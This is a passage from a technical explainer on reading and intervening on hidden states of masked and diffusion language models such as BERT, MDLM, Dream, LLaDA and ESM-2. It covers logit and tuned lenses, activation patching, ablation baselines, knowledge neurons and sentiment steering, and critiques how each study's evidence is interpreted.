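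The general subject of a text may be settled earlier than its words. Zhou and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the hidden states and tracked the features that distinguish sports news from business news. In MDLM's last analysed layer, these features reached half of their total growth by step 22 of 1,024. Features for positive or negative sentiment took until step 232. About 2% of the tokens are visible at step 22, and some of them may reveal the subject, so part of this early signal may reflect text the model has already written.

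### The noise level

MDLM's head requires an input that BERT's doesn't have. The model receives a number called the noise level, σ, which is higher when more of the text is masked. The last layer normalisation uses it to choose its scale and shift:

output = γ(σ) ⊙ x̂ + β(σ)

γ and β are the same for every input in BERT but change from step to step in MDLM, so the same MDLM hidden state can lead to different words at different noise levels.

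In the three-word toy model, a hidden state of (1, 2) gives "Paris" a logit of 2, "London" 3 and "the" 4. If the head first applies a scale of (3, 0.5), the state becomes (3, 1), and the logits become 6, 4 and 2. A researcher who left out the scale would read "the", although the model predicts "Paris".

When Zhou and colleagues multiplied MDLM's states directly by the output table, agreement never rose above about 8%, even with almost all of the text visible. With the full head and the right noise level, it reached 86.9%. They conclude that the states are essentially unreadable without the noise level, but the direct multiplication leaves out both the noise level and the rest of the final layer's processing. Running the full head with a wrong noise level would isolate the noise level's effect. SEDD also has a noise input, but its states were much easier to read directly, with agreement of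 up to 72%, compared with 86% for the full head.

The correction for common words also depends on the noise level, because the head's constant contribution to the logits now includes E·β(σ), which differs between steps. Subtracting the same constant at every step would leave some of the bias in place, and the remaining bias could look like a change in the model's predictions over time.

### Predictions shifted by one position

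Readers can misread Dream's hidden states in a different way because the model was adapted from Qwen2.5, a left-to-right model. In Qwen2.5, the state at each position predicts the next token, and Dream keeps this arrangement even though it can attend to tokens on both sides. Zhou and colleagues list this shift among their settings for Dream.

In "The capital of France is [MASK].", Dream's prediction for the blank comes from the state at "is", and the state at the blank predicts the full stop that follows. Someone who read Dream like BERT would find "." at the blank and might conclude that the model could not predict the answer.

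Because of the shift, researchers also have to sort the results by the position being predicted if they want to separate copying from prediction. For example, the state at "is" belongs to a visible position, but its prediction is for a masked one.

Dream's agreement at visible positions rose to 97.6% by step 32 of 64 and then fell to 66.4% at the last step. Zhou and colleagues think it fell because nearly complete texts are unlike most of Dream's training inputs. The fall needn't harm the output, because visible tokens stay fixed, but it lowers any score that combines visible and masked positions.

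### Gradual and abrupt changes between layers

In MDLM and SEDD, the readout's agreement with the finished text increased gradually with both layers and steps. In the larger models, it appeared abruptly, at around layer 22 of 28 in Dream and layer 26 of 32 in LLaDA. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a difference between small and large models, but the models also differ in depth, architecture and training. The readouts also differed, because the smaller models' results use the full head, which takes the noise level as an input, and Dream and LLaDA have no such input.

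An abrupt change in a raw projection may only mark the layer where the head can start to decode the states. In BERT, a fitted projection recovered many predictions at layers where the raw projection recovered almost none, and the same test would be useful here. Some evidence suggests that earlier layers in the large models contain plenty of information. With half of the tokens masked, a simple classifier distinguished positive from negative film reviews with 95.0% accuracy at layer 8 of Dream and 91.4% at layer 8 of LLaDA. This result concerns the tone of the whole text, though, not the identity of a missing word.

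Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at LLaDA in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, using 10 GSM8K problems with 128 tokens written in 64 steps. They read every layer with a raw projection and compared the top tokens with the finished text.

The early layers predicted few tokens correctly. Accuracy rose with depth at both masked and visible positions, most clearly in the last layers, and was higher at visible positions. The rise at masked positions shows that the late layers do more than copy the input. In those layers, the readout also changed from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong.

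The hidden states changed smoothly. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers was 0.930, or an angle of about 22 degrees. The readout can still change suddenly, because the top token switches as soon as one logit overtakes another. Small turns can also add up. If every layer turned the state by 22 degrees in a new direction, its similarity to the starting state would fall to 0.56 after eight layers.

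Zhong and colleagues excluded [MASK] from the readouts by suppressing its logit. This makes sense because an early state at a blank may resemble [MASK]'s embedding, even though the model should never write that token. But the exclusion can make a weak prediction look strong. Suppose the only tokens are [MASK], "box" and "the", with logits of 9, 4 and 3. "Box" has a probability of 0.7% with [MASK] included and 73% without it. Reporting [MASK]'s probability before its removal would help readers judge how seriously to take the rest of the list.

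The sample is only 10 texts, all solutions to maths problems. The accuracy curves cover just the positions up to the end of the current block. Each block has 32 tokens and the sampler writes an average of two per step, so it finishes a block in about 16 steps. The curves therefore show how well LLaDA predicts words it is about to write, but don't test predictions about later parts of the text.

LLaDA's last-layer states contain useful information that the written tokens don't pass on. Zhong and colleagues trained versions of the model to reuse these states in the next denoising step. On Countdown, a task where the model must use given numbers to reach a target, the instruction-tuned LLaDA scored 29.3% with this addition and 25.4% with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. On GSM8K, the same model barely improved over ordinary fine-tuning (83.5% against 83.2%), but the base version improved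 from 71.3% to 79.2%.

The researchers also removed layers while LLaDA was solving the 10 problems. The complete model solved seven. It solved three without layers 15 to 18, one without layers 29 to 32, and none without layers 1 to 4, even though the first four layers have almost no readable predictions.

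## Does the model use what the readout shows?

Removing LLaDA's first four layers showed that a model can depend on layers with almost no readable predictions. A readout can also show a word that the model doesn't use. Suppose the state at one of BERT's blanks contains two copies of "Paris" in different directions after layer 6, and later layers use only one. If the prediction head picks up the other copy, "Paris" will top the readout, but deleting that copy won't change BERT's answer.

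### Changing the state and watching the output

To find out whether later layers use some content, researchers have to change it and let the rest of the network run. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to do this, called activation patching, which takes three runs. The model first processes a source sentence about the Eiffel Tower. It then processes a target sentence, "The Colosseum is in the city of", and completes it with "Rome". In the third run, it processes the target sentence again, but researchers replace the hidden state at one layer and position with the state from the source run.

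In one example, the readout of the layer-20 state at "Tower" ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. Copying that state into the Colosseum sentence changed the prediction from "Rome" to "Paris". The readout was a fair guide to the state's effect, although its top word alone would have suggested "France".

Patching replaces a whole vector, so its effect on the output may come from parts of the vector that the readout doesn't depend on. A narrower test changes only the component that the readout depends on. If a change that lowers a middle layer's readout score for "Paris" also lowers the final probability of "Paris", and does so more than an equally large change in a random direction, later layers probably use that component. BERT requires recalculating the direction of the change for each state, because the GELU in its head makes the effect of a change on the readout depend on the rest of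 the vector.

The result also depends on what replaces the old content. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) uses four options for single neurons, and they apply equally to directions in a hidden state:

- zero
- the average value over other texts
- the value from a different text
- the value from a text chosen for the purpose, as in patching

In the toy model, the last-layer state (2, 0.5) leads to the prediction "Paris". Setting the first number to zero gives logits of 0 for "Paris", 0.5 for "London" and 1 for "the", so the prediction changes to "the". This change alone doesn't show that the first number held information specific to this sentence. Suppose the number averages 1.8 over all texts. Replacing it with 1.8 gives logits of 3.6 for "Paris", 2.3 for "London" and 1 for "the", so the prediction is still "Paris". In that case, most of the number is an average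 shared across texts, and setting it to zero mainly produces a state that the head never normally receives.

### Does the tuned lens rely on the same things as the model?

Belrose and colleagues tested their tuned lens in this way. They first searched for the directions in the hidden state that matter most to the lens. For each candidate direction v, they replaced the state's component along v with its average and measured how much the readout changed:

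σ(v) = average of D(lens(h) ‖ lens(h′))

Here h′ is the state after the replacement and D is the KL divergence. The search finds the direction with the largest σ, then the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on.

The team then made the same replacements inside the model, at every position at once, and measured the change in its final predictions. At layer 18 of 24 in Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model. Some directions hardly affected the lens, but removing any of them still changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. That change is small, but it means the model is sensitive to some content that has little effect on the lens.

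A second experiment, on Pythia 160M, tested whether the readout and the output also change in the same way. The researchers replaced the state's values along the ten most influential directions at each layer, at one position, with values from a randomly chosen text. They then compared the changes in the readout's and the output's log probabilities, using a cosine similarity that gives rare tokens little weight. Suppose the replacement changes the readout's log probabilities for "Paris", "London" and "the" by +1, 0 and −1. The similarity is 1 if the output's log probabilities change by +0.5, 0 and −0.5, because the measure ignores size, and −1 if they change by −1, 0 and +1.

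The similarity was higher in later layers, where less computation remains. At every layer, it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the raw projection.

These experiments are good evidence that the tuned lens doesn't rely on features the model ignores, but much weaker evidence that the word in the readout is already in the state. The hypothetical fitted map described earlier combined "France" and "capital" into "Paris" nine layers before the model did. Removing "France" would change both that map's readout and the model's answer, since the model needs "France" to retrieve "Paris". The map would therefore pass the test even though "Paris" was not yet in the state it read.

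These experiments all used left-to-right models. Nobody seems to have run the same tests on a fitted projection for BERT, whose head and normalisation both differ from Pythia's.

### How a protein model predicts the first amino acid

In *Retrieval and competition*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) traced much of the computation behind one prediction of the smallest ESM-2, a masked model with six layers and 8 million parameters. Cells start building a protein with the amino acid methionine, although they often cut it off afterwards. Jedryszek and Crook masked the first position of protein sequences and studied how the model fills it.

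The test set had 63 sequences: 20 real proteins, 20 shuffled versions with the same composition, 15 random strings, and 8 special cases such as one amino acid repeated many times. The model's top prediction was methionine for 57 of them. The other six were all repeats of a single amino acid, and for these the model ranked the repeated amino acid first and methionine second. The model also predicted methionine for most of a separate set of 500 real proteins whose recorded sequences do not start with it.

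The model mostly fills the first position with a default, the amino acid methionine. When a growing chain of alanine followed the masked position, methionine's logit stayed about the same while alanine's rose, overtaking it after nine or ten residues. Masking parts of a 20-residue chain reversed the effect.

To find the parts responsible, Jedryszek and Crook set the output of one part at a time to zero. Each layer has two such parts, an attention step and a feed-forward network, for a total of 12. They zeroed the part's output only at the masked position in one version of the test, and at every position in a stricter version.

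| Test | Main result |
|---|---|
| Masked position only | Only the attention step in layer 6 mattered widely: without it, the methionine prediction failed in 91% of sequences |
| Every position | The feed-forward networks in early layers became necessary too, most often those in layers 1, 2 and 4 |

The attention step in layer 6 has 20 heads, which are separate attention calculations run in parallel. The prediction depended mostly on one head, and removing it alone broke the prediction in about 65% of sequences. This head attends almost entirely to a special symbol that marks the start of the sequence. Blocking its attention to that symbol did as much damage as removing the whole head.

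The two tests disagree because the signal for methionine comes from the start symbol, where the early feed-forward networks help to build it. Switching those networks off only at the blank leaves the start symbol's state intact. In a reduced version of the network, running the early feed-forward networks at only the start symbol and the blank was enough to keep the prediction in every sequence, but running them at only one of the two positions was never enough. The prediction therefore survived without these networks at most positions, which counters the concern that zeroing a part everywhere simply breaks the network.

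Reading only the blank's states has the same problem as the first test. The methionine signal is at a different position until layer 6, so its absence from the blank's readout before then would not mean that the model lacks it. GPT-2's late prediction of "plasma" was a similar case.

The blank's own state contributes something else. Attention heads in earlier layers write information into it that marks it as the first position, and the head in layer 6 needs this information to find the start symbol. The two most important heads, one in layer 1 and one in layer 6, illustrate the dependence:

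| Attention heads left working | Methionine predicted |
|---|---|
| Layer 6 head only | 5% |
| Layer 1 head only | 50% |
| Both, with their outputs simply added at the end | 15% |
| Both, with layer 1 feeding into layer 6 | 100% |

The layer 1 head mainly changes what the later head looks up, so a method that measures only each head's direct contribution to the logits would miss most of the layer 1 head's effect.

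A tuned lens at layer 5 could easily misrepresent this process. The blank's state already indicates the first position, and the model nearly always predicts methionine there, so training would favor a lens that maps this position information to methionine. The readout would show methionine a layer before the model retrieves it. Erasing the position information would change both the readout and the final output, so Belrose and colleagues' test would not detect the error.

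It is also hard to see from a readout how the model suppresses methionine elsewhere in the sequence. At the internal positions tested, the full model never predicted methionine, but the reduced network did so 41% of the time. In the full model, other parts of the network outweigh the default prediction of methionine at those positions. Jedryszek and Crook's results concern one prediction in a very small model, so larger ESM-2 models may work differently.

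### Knowledge neurons in BERT

A more ambitious claim is that single neurons in BERT hold particular facts. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for such neurons in the feed-forward networks of the 12-layer BERT, which have 3,072 neurons each. In their experiment on idioms, Haviv and colleagues switched off neurons in GPT-2's feed-forward networks.

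Dai and colleagues worked with 27,738 facts, each in several wordings, such as "The capital of Ireland is [MASK]". For every neuron at the blank, they computed an attribution score:

score = w · ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

Here w is the neuron's normal activation, P is the probability of the right answer as a function of the neuron's activation, and P′ is the slope of P. The integral adds up the slopes as the activation rises from zero to w. The researchers approximated it in 20 steps.

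If only one neuron changes, as the formula specifies, the integral has a simple value:

score = P(w) − P(0)

If BERT gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.50 with the neuron set to zero, the neuron scores 0.10. For each wording, the team kept neurons that scored above a fifth of the highest score. Of these, they kept only the ones that recurred in about 70% or more of the wordings, adjusting this share for each relation until each fact had two to five neurons on average. This filter is meant to remove neurons that respond to one wording's grammar or vocabulary.

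The final sets contained 4.13 neurons per fact on average, mostly in the top layers. Two facts about the same relation shared 1.23 neurons, and facts about different relations shared only 0.09. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. Doing the same to neurons chosen for their high activation lowered the probability by 1.47% and 1.27%, respectively.

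The effect of switching the neurons off is weaker evidence than it looks, because the score selects neurons whose removal lowers the probability. The test appears to have used the same wordings as the selection, and if so, the selection itself would produce some of the fall. Choosing neurons on half of the wordings and testing them on the other half would avoid this. Doubling the neurons' activations is a somewhat better test, because the score covers only activations between zero and the normal value.

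The best independent evidence comes from text that Dai and colleagues collected from the web. With the answer masked, the neurons' average activation was 0.485 in texts that contained both the subject and the answer, 0.019 in texts chosen only for the subject, and −0.018 in random texts. The neurons for Dublin being Ireland's capital responded much more strongly to a sentence calling Dublin "the capital and largest city" (6.36) than to one calling it an iconic destination (1.27). They therefore respond to more than the two names, though the word "capital" could account for much of the difference.

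Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts. Each neuron adds a fixed vector v to the hidden state, in proportion to its activation. To change an answer, they subtracted the old answer's token embedding t from this vector and added eight times the new answer's embedding t′:

v_new = v − t + 8t′

The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. The edit treats a word's embedding as a direction that promotes the word, as a vocabulary projection does. Its partial success is direct evidence that such directions can influence BERT's output from the upper layers. But as with the words Ram and colleagues added to document vectors, adding something useful to a vector doesn't show that the original vector encoded anything in that form.

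### Neurons for grammar

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar. They used sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" must agree with a noun, as in "Carl cures those horses". In BERT, the search selected one neuron in the tenth layer for every pair with "these" or "those". It selected another, in the eleventh layer, for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of the pairs with "that".

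Switching off the plural neuron also lowered the probability of other plural words, such as "several" and "both", and of "scattered", which can describe a singular noun but usually comes before plural ones. Niu and colleagues take this as evidence that the neuron reflects how often words occur together, and conclude that feed-forward networks store patterns of expression rather than knowledge.

The interventions rarely changed which form BERT ranked higher. BERT ranked the right form higher in 100% of the main test pairs before the intervention and in 94.8% after it, the largest drop in the four sets reported. A clear fall in probability often doesn't change the ranking. For example, if "Dublin" has a probability of 0.60 and the runner-up 0.20, a 29% fall still leaves "Dublin" far ahead at about 0.43.

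For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests of the neuron-editing method in two other models, T5-XL and GPT-J, where it succeeded in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases. They also examined ROME, a method that edits feed-forward weights and nearly always changes how the model completes the edited sentence. After an edit that changed Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still linked "Ottawa is the capital of" with Canada. If the edit had changed a stored fact, the reversed sentence should have changed as well.

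Their evidence undermines the idea that a handful of neurons contains a fact, but it doesn't rule out that BERT uses those neurons. A neuron can contribute to an answer without determining it, especially if other parts of the network supply the same information. In the first-residue study, for example, ESM-2 still predicted methionine when the position signal was removed from the blank in any one layer, because other layers also supplied that signal.

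Niu and colleagues also found the neurons for grammar and for facts in the same top layers. They see this as refuting the view that BERT handles syntax in lower layers than meaning, but that inference is doubtful because their search finds neurons that affect the answer's probability at the blank. BERT may work out the grammar in layer 3 and still use a neuron in layer 10 to turn it into a choice between "this" and "these".

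### Later work on knowledge neurons

Several later studies keep the idea that neurons matter for facts but drop the fixed assignment of facts to neurons. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) reports that many facts have no consistent set of neurons across different wordings, and proposes that the neurons involved depend on the query. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues that a model stores more facts than it has neurons, so some neurons must be involved in several facts. It therefore recommends studying learned features, such as those of a sparse autoencoder.

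*Darkness Visible* (2026) applied Dai and colleagues' scoring to one layer of a left-to-right model for 20 prompts, and found largely the same neurons whatever the fact. On average, 7.3 of each prompt's top 20 neurons belonged to a group of 27 that the paper calls routing neurons, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Switching off the top 20 raised the right answer's probability by 8.0 percentage points. According to the paper, these neurons push the model towards function words such as "the", and the facts arrive through attention.

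The rise is puzzling, because setting a single neuron with a positive score to zero should lower the probability. But the combined effect of 20 neurons may differ from the sum of their separate effects, and the test may also have computed or ranked the scores differently. The result probably doesn't carry over to BERT unchanged. Dai and colleagues found almost no overlap between the neurons for different relations, whereas eight of the routing neurons each appeared in at least 16 of the 20 prompts. *Darkness Visible* doesn't settle the question for BERT.

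*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) gives more support to localisation. It searches for neurons tied to a person or thing across many questions, rather than to a single fact. For many of these entities, though not all, controlling a few neurons in early layers was enough to make a model give answers consistent with that entity. This is compatible with Dai and colleagues' finding most of their neurons near the top of BERT, because selecting the subject early and producing the answer late are different steps.

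### Where sentiment is readable and where changing it matters

Zhou and colleagues directly compared how readable sentiment is in the hidden states of MDLM, the 12-layer masked diffusion model, with how much changing those states influences its output. To measure readability, they trained a film-review classifier on each layer's states, like the classifiers used for Dream and LLaDA. To measure influence, they pushed sparse-autoencoder features linked to sentiment towards positive or negative in three neighbouring layers while the model wrote new texts. They then recorded the swing, the difference in the share of positive texts between the two extremes.

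| Layers changed (counted from zero) | Classifier accuracy in these layers | Swing |
|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | 82.7–84.0% | 74.2 points |
| 7–9 | 84.0–84.7% | 70.3 points |
| 8–10 | 84.0–84.7% | 62.1 points |
| 9–11 | 84.0–84.4% | 59.8 points |

The classifier was most accurate in layers 8 to 11, but changing layers 5 to 7 moved the output most. Accuracy differed by less than a point between these layers, which could easily be chance with 2,000 reviews. The swings in the output differed more clearly, and the classifier's accuracy gave no useful indication of where they would be largest.

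Zhou and colleagues explain the pattern by distance to the output. A change in layers 5 to 7 passes through more of the network, which can amplify it, while the last steps may partly undo a late change. If so, a large swing doesn't mean the model's own use of sentiment is concentrated in those layers. The early changes also disturbed the text slightly more, making it less predictable to another language model.

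Distance can't be the whole explanation. In SEDD, which has the same architecture as MDLM but a different training objective, the later layers had far more influence (90.8 points for layers 8 to 10, compared with 38.8 for layers 5 to 7). Its classifier accuracy was also highest near the top. In LLaDA, the strongest single sentiment features were in layer 14, but changing layer 26 had the greatest effect. Zhou and colleagues consider this similar to MDLM, but in LLaDA the most effective layer comes after the one with the strongest features, which is the reverse of the order in MDLM.

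These comparisons used classifiers trained to detect the tone of a whole text, so the best layers for a vocabulary projection may differ. In a readout, the layer where "box" first ranks high may not be the layer where a change would most affect the answer. Researchers could measure both in BERT at the same blanks by lowering the readout's top word by a fixed number of logits at each layer and recording how far its final probability falls.
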